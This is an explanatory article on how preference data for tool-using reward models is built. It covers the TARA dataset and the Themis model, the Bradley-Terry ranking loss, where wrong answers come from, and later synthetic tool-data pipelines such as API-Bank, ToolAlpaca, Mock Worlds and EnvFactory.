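# Building tool-use training data for reward models with wrong answers written by language models

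## Reward models, tool calls and the need for wrong answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to give better answers higher scores. Developers of language models use one in place of human judgement because they cannot pay people to read every answer a model produces during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which a developer adds a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a question and an answer into a single score.

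The simplest use of that number is to rank answers. A language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit for answers that are requests to outside software. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, make 32 attempts at each question and kept the one their reward model scored highest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. However, the reward model was more than twenty times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, and the gain for one 32-billion-parameter language model was only 2.1 points.

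Reward models can also filter training data. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Average accuracy was 61.0% after training on 16,000 examples of tool use, 58.4% after training on a random half of them, and 62.5% after training on the half that their reward model scored highest. They report one figure per version, so the filtered half's 1.5-point lead over the full set is weak evidence. Its 4.1-point lead over the random half is better evidence that the scores picked out good examples.

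In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, a systematic mistake in the scores can become a regular pattern in the language model's answers, so the reward model's training data matters a great deal.

### Learning from pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a question with a better answer (the positive) and a worse one (the negative). Lambert points out that the positive need not be correct, as long as it is better than the negative. In tool-use data, though, the positive is usually correct and the negative incorrect.

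The standard way to learn from such pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer is that answer's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts that difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference:

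loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) )

Here x is the question, y+ the positive, y− the negative, and the logarithm is the natural one. Some worked values:

| Score of positive | Score of negative | Probability that the positive is better | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

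The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart. The push is strong when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues add a small penalty to their objective to keep the scores centred on zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends evaluating a reward model by measures such as accuracy on unseen pairs, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

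The formula also shows why negatives are necessary, since without a worse answer there is no score to subtract. A model trained only to give correct answers high scores could succeed by giving every input the same high score, and more correct answers would never reveal the fault.

Other training methods also need wrong answers. Some reward models learn from single answers labelled right or wrong, and they need examples of both. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained a model that reads two responses side by side, writes an evaluation and names the better one. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. In preliminary experiments, they had tried scoring one response at a time, but the model imitated the spread of scores in its training set instead of learning to analyse the responses. Their model is called ToolRM,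 as is an unrelated one by Agarwal and colleagues, so the names Qwen ToolRM (Li and Tu's) and IBM ToolRM (Agarwal's) distinguish them.

Nothing in the loss refers to correctness, so a reward model can learn to score answers by features unrelated to it. Suppose the score is simply a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as whether its arithmetic is sound, how long it is and whether it ends in a full stop. One training step changes each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature between the positive and the negative. Features that both answers share therefore cancel out, while those that only the positive has gain weight, whether or not they have anything to do with being right. If every correct answer in a dataset ended in a full stop and no wrong one did, the full stop would gain weight on every pair, just as sound arithmetic would, and it is much easier to detect. Real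 reward models form their own features, but training still favours those that distinguish positives from negatives.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists higher scores for longer answers among the limitations of this loss, and advises developers to correct for length explicitly. Length is one example of a surface pattern, a feature of wording or format that predicts the label without bearing on correctness. Comparisons made by people also contain surface patterns, but the risk is greater when different processes produce the positives and negatives, because any feature peculiar to one process then correlates with the label.

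### Using tools to judge, and judging tool use

A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, giving its name and arguments. What the program returns is the observation. The request often takes the form of a short piece of JSON, a plain-text data format:

```
{"name": "get_weather_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "days": 1}}
```

In the example, a user wants a weather report for a meeting in Lisbon. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it from its dataset of tool calls. When the forecast tool received "Lisbon" as the city, the observation was an error message in Portuguese: the tool had no city under that name, and another tool could list the available ones. A call to a second tool, for the current temperature, returned the observation 27.7.

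Tool calls enter reward modelling at two different points, which are easy to confuse. In one task the reward model itself calls tools, in order to check an answer. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built a model of this kind, Themis, along with the dataset TARA to train it. One of their examples concerns Karlee, who has 100 grapes and three-fifths as many strawberries, and gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit. How many pieces does she have left? The two answers in a preference pair for this question could run as follows:

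- **Better:** 60 grapes and 36 strawberries remain, 96 pieces in all.
- **Worse:** 60 grapes and 34 strawberries remain, 94 pieces in all.

The worse answer, the one Li and colleagues print, goes wrong only in the subtraction 60 − 24. Themis sends the equations to a calculator, and the observation shows that this one is false. Themis then writes out its reasoning and scores the answer −4.70. A text-only reward model, which sees the question and answer but cannot call tools, scores the same answer 3.21. The contrast is suggestive, but the two models' scores have different zero points, so a proper test would compare each model's score for the wrong answer with its score for the right one.

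For long answers, the useful tool is more often a search engine. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two long answers to encyclopaedic, scientific and medical questions. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 54% of the time without tools and 63% with tools to retrieve evidence.

In the other task, the reward model judges tool calls made by a different model and doesn't need to run any program itself. IBM ToolRM, for example, takes the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and a proposed call, and returns a score. The Lisbon conversation supplies a preference pair. After the error, the user asks for another try with the correct city name or the coordinates.

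- **Better:** a call to get_weather_forecast with the city "Lisboa" and 1 day.
- **Worse:** a call to get_weather_forecast with the city "Lisbon" and 1 day.

The two calls differ by only one word, and the evidence against the worse call is already in the conversation. Other pairs differ by a single digit, as in an example from Agarwal and colleagues where the wrong call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6.

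Reward models trained on ordinary prose do not reliably learn to tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones. Agarwal and colleagues took eight models that had scored well on a general benchmark and tested them on 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. Most did poorly, though some did better.

A reward model that checks answers with tools needs different training data from one that judges tool use. Training a model to check answers requires right and wrong answers, each with the tool calls, observations and reasoning that test it, while training a model to judge tool use requires right and wrong calls.

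### Why wrong answers are in short supply

Most existing datasets contain neither kind of pair, because people compile them to show models what to do. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, pairs each problem with a correct worked solution. Li and colleagues found that their sources for TARA usually contained only positive answers. One exception was a set of web-based answers that already included a preferred and a rejected answer to each question.

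Function-calling datasets have the same gap, since they typically record a user's request, the available tools and the correct call. Pötzsch and colleagues describe preference data for tool calls as "extremely scarce" and say that the labelling criteria in general-purpose preference datasets capture neither the format of a call nor the validity of its arguments.

Developers could pay people to make the comparisons. Lambert estimates that doing this well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and notes that buyers must book labelling work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Questions that call for tools probably slow the work further, because the person comparing two answers may also need a calculator or a search engine. Hu and colleagues write that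 pairs of long, fact-heavy answers are hard to collect, partly because of annotation costs.

As of late 2026, some kinds of training data are much scarcer than others. The TOUMAII dataset contains about 4.5 million pairs of tool calls, roughly ten times as many as the largest earlier collection its makers know of. The datasets for reward models that check answers with tools are much smaller. OpenReward's has about 27,000 training pairs, and TARA's has fewer than 14,000. A dataset's size also doesn't measure the quality of its wrong answers, and language models produced all of those in TOUMAII.

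The last row of the table above shows why useful wrong answers are hard to get. Once the reward model can easily identify an answer as wrong, the pair has almost no further effect on training, so useful negatives have to be plausible. They come from three main sources. A written negative is a wrong answer that a language model composed on request, as GPT-4 did for the arithmetic questions in TARA. A rule-altered negative is a correct answer that a fixed program has changed, for example by swapping a number. A collected negative is a wrong answer that a model gave while trying to answer correctly, like the repeated "Lisbon" in the weather conversation.

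## How the TARA dataset was built

Li and colleagues built TARA, the Tool-Augmented Reward Dataset, to train Themis, a reward model that checks answers with tools. They presented both at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. TARA contains 13,604 training pairs, and both answers in a pair come with a tool-use record: a thought about what needs checking, a tool call, the observation the tool returns, and a rationale (the written reasoning that leads from the observation to a verdict on the answer).

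Most of the questions and correct answers came from published datasets. Those datasets had no tool-use records, and most had no wrong answers, so the pipeline had to add both. Its four steps were choosing the tools, collecting questions with answers, generating the records, and filtering them. GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in 2023, did most of the writing, and people ran the tools.

### Tools and source material

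Themis can choose one of seven tools or none, so the list of tools includes an empty entry. An eighth category, Multi-Tools, contains questions that need the calendar and then the weather service, such as what the weather is like in a city some days after a given date.

| Tool | What it does | Questions and positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Evaluates arithmetic | GSM8K, school mathematics problems | GPT-4 |
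| Code | Runs programs | HumanEval and MBPP, short programming tasks with tests | StarCoderBase, an open code-writing model |
| Translator | Translates between more than 200 languages | MLQA, questions and answers in seven languages | GPT-4 |
| WikiSearch | Looks up Wikipedia | Natural Questions, real queries to Google's search engine | GPT-4 |
| Google Search | Searches the web | WebGPT Comparisons, pairs of long answers | The same dataset |
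| Calendar | Finds weekdays and counts days | Templates | Rules |
| Weather | Reports the weather for a city and date | Templates, filled in from the weather service | Rules |
| Multi-Tools | Calendar, then Weather | Templates | Rules |

GSM8K suits a calculator unusually well, because its solutions mark most of their sums in a form that a program can read. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023), a project that converted arithmetic datasets into one common format, gives the example of Natalia, who sold 24 clips in May. Her solution contains this line:

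```
48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24
```

The part in double angle brackets is the annotation. The Calc-X team recomputed the annotated calculations with an algebra program and found that the results matched the values in the data, so the arithmetic in TARA's Calculator positives is probably sound. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model generated the annotations. This process very rarely produced a wrong annotation, but it fairly often skipped a line that could have had one.

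Other tools give weaker evidence. The Translator only puts the text into a language that the reward model handles better. It can't confirm or refute an answer, so the reward model must judge the translation from what it learned in training. A search engine may return passages that don't bear on the point in dispute.

For Calendar, Weather and Multi-Tools, Li and colleagues had no dataset to start from and generated the questions from templates. The weather template is "What is the {weather} in {city} on {date}?" ChatGPT supplied variations on the wording. A program then filled in each combination of a city, a date in June 2023 and one of seven quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind speed. The Calendar questions ask for the weekday of a date, the number of days between two dates, or the date a given number of days after another.

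For weather questions, the positive answer came from the weather service, and a rule altered it to make the negative answer. The labels are therefore very reliable if the service is taken as correct. But the observation always agrees with the positive answer, so the reward model only has to compare two values, and few real questions are that simple to check. Li and colleagues also list the rules among the limitations of their method, because each new tool of this kind needs its own.

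### Three roles for GPT-4 and one for people

To generate the records, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 three roles, which they call agents, each with its own prompt. Human participants acted as intermediaries between the agents and the tools.

| Role | Who fills it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-generation agent | GPT-4 | Question and positive | Negative |
| Tool agent | GPT-4 | Question and one answer | Thought, choice of tool, arguments |
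| Tool operator | A person | Tool call | Observation |
| Rationale agent | GPT-4 | Question, answer, calls and observations | Explanation and score |

The negative-generation agent has to write an answer that is wrong but, in the paper's word, "indistinguishable" from the positive one. This presumably means that the negative should look like the positive and differ only in being wrong, since a reward model could not learn from two answers with no difference between them.

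The tool agent decides whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. It can request several calls in a row, as the Multi-Tools questions require. People run the calls and record the results as evidence, but they do not write or rank the answers.

Some pairs skipped one or more of the roles. The WebGPT pairs already had a negative, so Li and colleagues used only the tool agent and the rationale agent on them. For the template questions, they used rules to generate both the tool calls and the answers.

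The grape problem from the previous section shows how the roles fit together. Li and colleagues print it as an output of the trained Themis, which learned to write records in the same format as its training data. The pipeline would produce a pair like this one as follows.

1. **Starting material.** The question comes from GSM8K with its correct solution, in which each friend gets 20 grapes and 12 strawberries and Karlee keeps 96 pieces.
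2. **Negative.** The negative-generation agent reads the question and the solution. It returns a solution that follows the same path but gives the remaining strawberries, 60 − 24, as 34.
3. **Tool call.** The tool agent reads the question and the wrong solution. Its thought is that the arithmetic needs checking, and its call sends the equations to the calculator. It doesn't have to work them out from the prose, because GSM8K's notation already sets them apart and the call can copy them.
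4. **Observation.** A person runs the calculator and records the result: 60 − 24 is not 34.
5. **Rationale.** The rationale agent reads everything so far, explains that the subtraction is wrong and gives the answer a low score.

The correct solution goes through steps 3 to 5 separately. There the calculator confirms every equation, and the rationale ends in a high score.

The calculator helps in this example because the mistake is in the arithmetic. Suppose GPT-4 had instead written a solution in which Karlee gives fruit to only one friend. She would keep 80 grapes and 48 strawberries, or 128 pieces in all. Every equation in that solution would be correct, so the calculator would confirm them all and the record would contain no evidence against the answer. The rationale agent would have to find the mistake by rereading the question. A tool-use record can therefore include checks that don't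 test the part of the solution that is wrong.

The same difficulty is more common with search. In one of the printed examples, the question is why people still vouch for supply-side economics, the theory that lower taxes and less regulation are the best way to produce economic growth. Themis searched for a definition of the term, found results that matched the answer's definition almost word for word, and gave the answer a score of 38.81. The search confirmed the definition, but it could not show whether the answer explained the theory's continuing appeal. People comparing two answers to such a question may well care more about the explanation than the definition.

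### Whether the rationale agent saw the label

The project's code repository, ernie-research's *Tool Augmented Reward Model* (2024), prints one complete training record. The question asks for the weekday of 3 May 2004. These are its main parts, slightly shortened:

| Part | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "2004-05-03 is Monday" | "2004-05-03 is Friday" |
| Label | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tool call | Calendar, weekday of 2004-05-03 | Calendar, weekday of 2004-05-03 |
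| Observation | Monday | Monday |
| Rationale | The answer agrees with the tool's result | The answer contradicts the tool's result |
| Rationale agent's score | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The tool calls and observations are the same in both cases, and only the answers and rationales differ. The rationale states the verdict, so a reward model given the rationale can judge the answer with little need to compare it with the observation.

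It therefore matters whether GPT-4 saw the label before writing the rationale. If it did, it only had to justify a given verdict, which it could do even when the observation was inconclusive. Otherwise, it had to reach the verdict from the evidence, so its errors would be errors of judgement, and any disagreement between its score and the label would be a sign that the label might be wrong.

The paper's main description of the roles does not make clear whether GPT-4 judged the answers itself or repeated labels it had been shown. In that description, the rationale agent uses the question and answer, the tool calls and the observations to produce the reward, and no label is mentioned. The repository's front page describes the data fields but does not include the prompts. The training record stores the agent's score separately from the label, which would be a little odd if one were simply a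 copy of the other. But the two scores match in both halves of the example, as they would in either case.

Anyone with the dataset could learn more about whether GPT-4 made its own judgments by comparing the two scores in every record. Frequent disagreement would be good evidence that it did. Perfect agreement would be harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues could have shown GPT-4 the labels or removed the records in which its scores disagreed with the labels. The WebGPT pairs would be the most informative, because GPT-4 would not always predict which of two long answers people preferred, though it can easily distinguish Friday from Monday.

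### Filters and other controls

Li and colleagues reformatted the negatives to match the positives in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure. This addresses surface patterns like the full stop in the previous section, but it doesn't remove differences in what the answers say, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be more specific than right ones.

The records then went through a filter. Li and colleagues dropped a record for any of these reasons:

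- its format was invalid;
- it took more than three rounds of tool use;
- it lacked a relevant tool call;
- the tool's result contained a parsing error.

After this they paired each original answer with its negative.

These four tests check form, removing records that a training program could not use or that clearly strayed from the task. They don't establish that the negative (the answer labelled wrong) is actually wrong, that the observation is relevant to the question, or that the rationale follows from the observation. An acceptable answer mislabelled as wrong would pass all four if its record was well formed.

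One of Themis's own outputs is a well-formed record in which the tool contributed nothing to the verdict. The question was why people react to danger with fight or flight when staying calm might serve them better. Themis first wrote that the answer was established knowledge and needed no tool, but then called Google Search with an empty query. The observation was a dictionary entry for the word "none", probably because the software had turned the empty query into that word. In its rationale, Themis wrote that the search had not helped, and it rejected the answer for ignoring the part of the question about staying calm, which is a reasonable objection. Li and colleagues present the case as evidence that Themis can cope with bad observations.

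To prepare Themis for tool failures, Li and colleagues removed 1% of the observations during training. In one example they print, a Wikipedia search returns only an error message. The question asks what the Chinese writing system is called, and the rationale still rejects the answer "Standard Mandarin", saying that it is a spoken language. Training on such cases should make Themis less dependent on a working tool. It also teaches Themis to give a verdict without evidence, which helps only when the information it learned earlier is correct.

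Li and colleagues report no measured error rate for the negatives, which is the largest gap in their account of quality control. They could have estimated one by having people read a few hundred written negatives and count those that were acceptable answers. The rate is probably low for Calculator, since a different final number is nearly always wrong. It is harder to guess for WikiSearch, because many factual questions have more than one acceptable answer and GPT-4 could have replaced one with another.

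We also can't tell from the published totals how much the filter removed. Li and colleagues write that they drew 1,000 problems from GSM8K, but their table lists 1,031 Calculator pairs across the training and test sets. At least one of these figures must be approximate, so we can't use them to calculate a rejection rate.

### Where the negatives come from

GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in a little under three fifths of TARA's pairs. The table below groups the pairs by the source of the wrong answer, using the paper's counts for each tool.

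| Origin of the negative | Tools | Training pairs | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it on request | Calculator, Translator, WikiSearch | 7,958 | 58.5% | 50.2% |
| People ranked it below another answer | Google Search | 3,932 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| A rule altered a correct answer | Calendar, Weather, Multi-Tools | 1,228 | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| A model wrote code that failed its tests | Code | 486 | 3.6% | 12.9% |

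Most of the wrong answers written by language models are to factual questions. WikiSearch accounts for 5,399 of them, Translator for 1,682 and Calculator for 877. Calculator problems, like the one about Karlee's fruit, make up about 6% of the training set.

The meaning of the label depends on where the negative answer came from. A program that fails its tests is wrong, provided the tests are right, and establishing this doesn't require a language model's judgment. When a rule changes the correct weekday to another one, the result is certainly wrong. The label is less conclusive for the WebGPT negatives. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, and its comparison data record which of two answers people preferred, so the less preferred answer may contain no false statement. ernie-research allows for this by defining the negative as an answer that is "incorrect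 or suboptimal".

The repository also describes TARA as "comparison data of human preferences". This fits the WebGPT pairs, but no person compared the answers in the other 71%. In those pairs, the answer from the source dataset or the tool counts as better, and the answer produced by GPT-4, a rule or a code model counts as worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Google Search portion, much of which originates in Reddit questions, is hard to learn from and needs careful cleaning and human annotation.

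The paper's text gives 1,469 test pairs, but its counts for the separate tools add up to 1,529. The error is almost certainly in the Calendar row, which lists 166 pairs where it should list 106. The paper reports that one text-only reward model ranked 63.21% of the Calendar pairs correctly, which matches 67 out of 106 but no whole number out of 166. Changing 166 to 106 also removes exactly the 60 surplus pairs. The shares in the table above use the corrected count.

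More importantly, the test set has a different mix of pairs from the training set. Rule-altered negatives are 9% of the training pairs but 28% of the test pairs, while the WebGPT share falls from 29% to 9%. Li and colleagues calculate average accuracy over all test pairs, so these template questions count about three times as much in the average as in training. One correct lookup is enough to tell which answer is right on these questions, and Themis ranked at least 99% of them correctly, so an average weighted like the training set would be lower.

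### How Themis learns from the records

Themis starts from Vicuna-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. It has to learn two things at once, namely how to write a tool-use record and how to turn the finished record into a score. Its training objective has a part for each:

```
total loss = ranking loss
           + α × ( sum over tool calls of [ call loss + β × observation loss ]
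                   + ω × rationale loss )
```

The ranking loss is the same as in the previous section, except that each score now depends on the whole record as well as the question and answer.

In another printed example, the question is whether gravity could drive a perpetual motion machine. Themis searched the web and scored the correct explanation 1.48 and a joke answer about a spinning top −0.71. The gap of 2.19 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that the first answer is better and a ranking loss of about 0.11.

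The other three losses are next-token losses, the standard losses for training a language model. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. For example, the loss is about 0.11 if Themis gives the correct next token of a calculator call a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Training on many records this way makes Themis more likely to produce thoughts, calls and rationales like those in TARA.

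The three weights control which parts of the record Themis is trained to write. Li and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments, and β and ω can each be 0 or 1.

| Setting | What it switches off |
|---|---|
| α = 0 | All learning from the text of the records, which leaves an ordinary reward model |
| β = 0 | Learning to predict observations |
| ω = 0 | Learning to write rationales |

No setting turns off only the tool calls. The formula above omits a loss on the positive answers that the paper adds in its appendix.

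The observation loss is the least obvious of these terms, because the tool supplies the observation when Themis is in use. The loss trains Themis to predict that the calculator will reject 60 − 24 = 34 before it receives the result. This could teach Themis something about arithmetic and about what tool results usually look like, but it could also encourage Themis to rely on its own prediction. In the experiments with all tools together, setting β to 0 lowered average accuracy by about 2 points and setting ω to 0 lowered it by 4, so both terms seem to help on TARA's own test set.

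The paper describes these settings as masking the observation and the rationale. As the formula is written, however, a weight of 0 only removes the penalty for failing to predict a piece of text. The text stays in the record that Themis reads before giving a score, so a model trained with β = 0 could still make full use of the calculator's result. The comparison therefore measures the value of learning to predict observations rather than the value of having them.

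In training, the score follows a record that GPT-4 and a working tool produced, with a rationale that usually ends in the right verdict, but in use Themis writes the thought, the tool call and the rationale itself. If it sends the calculator the wrong equation or misreads the result, it will base its score on a kind of faulty record that was rare in its training data. The ranking loss does little to train it to recover from such mistakes.

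Later work has moved away from imitating written records. Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward with reinforcement learning. The model makes its own tool calls, and the training rewards both its tool use and the accuracy of its final judgement. This method depends less on rationales written by another model but more on the labels, because it rewards the right judgement only if the label identifies the better answer.

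## What models and people do in later tool-data pipelines

People ran every tool call that GPT-4 requested for TARA and recorded the results by hand, which limited the dataset's size. In later pipelines, software runs the tools, and language models have taken over other jobs, such as inventing the tools, writing users' requests, playing the users and checking the finished records.

Most of these pipelines produce correct examples for training models to use tools, not preference pairs. But a developer can use those examples to train a reward model by pairing each correct call with a wrong one. If the supposedly correct call is a mistake, the reward model learns to prefer that mistake.

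### Splitting the writing into roles

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes one dataset built with people and another built with models, so their costs are easy to compare. The dataset built with people tests how well language models use tools. Engineers spent 98 working days programming its 73 tools, and computer science students wrote dialogues that used them. Two students discussed each dialogue and two more checked it. The work cost about $8 per dialogue, and 314 of the 400 passed the check.

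The second is a training set, which ChatGPT wrote for about $0.10 per dialogue. It filled five roles in turn, each with its own prompt:

1. Invent subject areas, such as healthcare or fitness.
2. Invent tools for each area, with some real tools as examples.
3. Choose one or more of the tools and write a request that needs them.
4. Write the tool calls, make up the tools' responses and answer the user.
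5. Test whether the dialogue meets the project's criteria, and discard it if not.

This produced 1,888 dialogues for roughly $190. They would have cost about $15,000 at the students' rate. The human annotators could also think of only 100 tools, while the training set has 2,138.

Splitting the work into roles helped more than using a better model. When Li, Zhao and colleagues put all the requirements into a single prompt, 5% of ChatGPT's output was usable, compared with 25% of GPT-4's. When they split the work into five roles, still using ChatGPT, annotators judged 94% of a random sample of 100 dialogues usable.

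The final test accounts for only part of this improvement. It discarded 35% of the dialogues, and annotators agreed with 78% of those rejections. About 69% of the dialogues were therefore usable before the test (0.65 × 94% + 0.35 × 22%). Dividing the task raised the usable share from 5% to about 69%, and the test then raised it to 94%. The test also discarded about one in nine of the usable dialogues, a small loss at ten cents each.

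Two later projects suggest the same conclusion. *ToolWeave* (2026), a pipeline for long dialogues with several tool calls, attributes its data's realism to the pipeline's structure rather than the writing model's size. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports that replacing commercial models with strong open ones reduced data quality moderately and the trained model's performance only slightly.

Inventing tools also makes it easier to create many of them. For *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) took brief descriptions of web services from a public list and had ChatGPT write full documentation for each. The services did not have to work, because a model would simulate them. The dataset has 3,938 examples for 426 tools. With the number of examples held fixed, a model trained on 400 tools completed 70% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for a model trained on ten.

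The collections then grew quickly. For *ToolACE*, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 26,507 tools and had several agents, played by models, produce dialogues about them. *APIGen* (2024) has fewer tools, 3,673, but all of them can be run. Its dataset contains 60,000 examples.

By 2026, pipelines were generating tasks together with the environments where models attempt them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-235B to generate 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of about four tools. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulates both the user and the tools. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write working programs instead of simulating the tools, which produced 842 tools in 85 environments. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generated new tasks for existing software environments, concentrating on sequences of steps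 that were rare in its data.

| Pipeline | Source of the tasks | Who calls the tools | What answers the calls | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA | Existing datasets and templates | GPT-4 | Real tools, which people ran | Fixed rules |
| API-Bank, training set | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| ToolAlpaca | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | Fixed rules |
| Mock Worlds | Qwen3-235B | The model in training | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, using written criteria |
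| EnvFactory | DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-30B | The same models | Programs, mostly by Kimi-K2-Thinking | Software tests, then a choice among several attempts |
| Trajectory2Gym | A task generator | A teacher model | Existing software | Fixed rules and the software's own test of success |

### What the simulated user knows

In TARA, the user contributes only the question. Many real requests take several turns, so later pipelines need something to play the user. In ToolAlpaca, ChatGPT played the user, writing the request after reading the tool's documentation and supplying missing details when the assistant asked for them.

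*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first produces detailed task blueprints, then generates the dialogue by simulating an exchange between a human and an agent. Because each task is fixed in advance, a later check can compare the dialogue with it.

A language model simulating a user can easily provide information that a real user wouldn't have. Someone booking a hotel knows the city but not the hotel's ID in the booking system, whereas a model given the system's data could supply that ID. Xu and colleagues therefore use a model to sort each tool's inputs into those a person could provide and those that only an earlier tool call could reveal. They give the simulated user only the first kind.

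Lyu and colleagues go further and withhold information on purpose. In one task, the user asks for a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident but doesn't mention that the resident prefers speaking to typing and can record messages of up to 90 seconds. The model has to ask about these details before it can use the transcription tool properly.

Withholding some details at the start of a task made a large difference in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. On the retail tasks of TAU-2, a benchmark of customer service conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 32.5% before training, 35.3% after training on tasks that gave all the details at the start, and 57.2% after training on tasks that withheld some of them. Xu and colleagues also made requests vaguer, by replacing explicit names with references to the context and leaving out steps that a model could infer, but they gained at most one percentage point on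 a different benchmark. However, they tested this with only 250 training examples and trained by imitation, while Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the requests themselves.

The same problem arises with the model that makes the tool calls. For example, a recorded call might cancel an order using an order number that appears nowhere earlier in the conversation. The call may run without error, but a reward model trained to prefer it would learn to reward a lucky guess or the use of information the assistant should not have had.

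Hu, Wen and colleagues exclude such calls from what their model learns to imitate. They keep a call only if it ran without an error and the identifiers in it had already appeared in the request, a user's reply or a tool's response. The whole task must also have succeeded, with the required steps in the right order. This stricter rule raised the average score over three benchmarks to 68.0%, from 65.2% with a looser rule that accepted calls from successful tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the result is only suggestive.

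### What answers a tool call

The largest change since TARA is in how pipelines obtain the observation. The methods differ in whether the same call always returns the same answer and whether that answer is true.

| What answers the call | Example | Same answer each time? | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live service | TARA's web search | Not necessarily | The real world |
| A saved copy of real results | API-Bank's test set | Yes | The real world, at the time of saving |
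| A language model | ToolAlpaca, Mock Worlds | Only with extra measures | The model's memory or invention |
| A program with its own database | EnvFactory | Yes, from the same starting state | Data that a model wrote |

Repeatability matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same task many times and learns from the differences in score. If the same tool call returns a helpful response in one attempt and a useless one in the next, some of those differences are due to luck. Live services also add costs and delays, and a training run makes a very large number of calls.

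Lyu and colleagues keep a list of past calls and responses for each task so that a tool simulated by a language model responds consistently. When a new call arrives, Qwen3-30B searches the list for a call with the same meaning. If it finds one, it returns the recorded response. Otherwise, it writes a new response and adds it to the list. The lists average about 30 entries, so the whole list fits in the model's prompt.

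This keeps the responses consistent but doesn't make them true. In the newsletter task, the simulated user says that there is an 85-second recording and gives a made-up web address for it. Qwen3-30B, playing the transcription tool, returns a reminiscence about planting marigolds, with a confidence score of 0.96. There was no recording to check the transcript against. Later in the same dialogue, the model plays a tool that finds literary quotations and returns a line by Wordsworth. The line and the poem it is attributed to are both real, but no step in the pipeline would have caught a false attribution. The pipeline would have added a false response to the list and returned it whenever the model in training repeated the call.

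Programs avoid some of these problems. Xu and colleagues divide the programming among three agents. A search agent finds documentation of real services and drafts a design, and a code agent writes the database and the tools. A test agent then checks that the tools match their descriptions, run, return the expected results and change the database correctly, and it reports any faults. The programs must not read the real clock, and lookups must use stored data. Each environment took about three minutes of computing time, so all 85 would take a little over four hours, whereas API-Bank's engineers needed 98 days for their 73 tools.

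But a language model also writes the data that these programs look up, so an exchange rate or a weather report can be consistent and still fictional. This probably does little harm to a reward model that judges tool calls. It judges whether a call suits the request, the tool's rules and the earlier observations, so the Lisbon example from the first section would work just as well with an imaginary city.

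A reward model that checks factual answers needs more care, because labels from a fictional database don't show whether an answer is true in the real world. Fictional facts could still help, because the reward model could not have learned them in earlier training and would have to use the observation. None of these pipelines tests that idea.

Some evidence suggests that practice with invented tools carries over to real ones. Tang and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on ToolAlpaca and used GPT-4 to score it on new tools. It completed 70.0% of the tasks with simulated tools and 61.4% of those with real ones, up from 16.0% and 12.3% before training. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored only about two points lower on the real tools than on the simulated ones, so part of what Vicuna learned may have been specific to simulation. That explanation is uncertain because the two test sets had only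 100 and 114 tasks.

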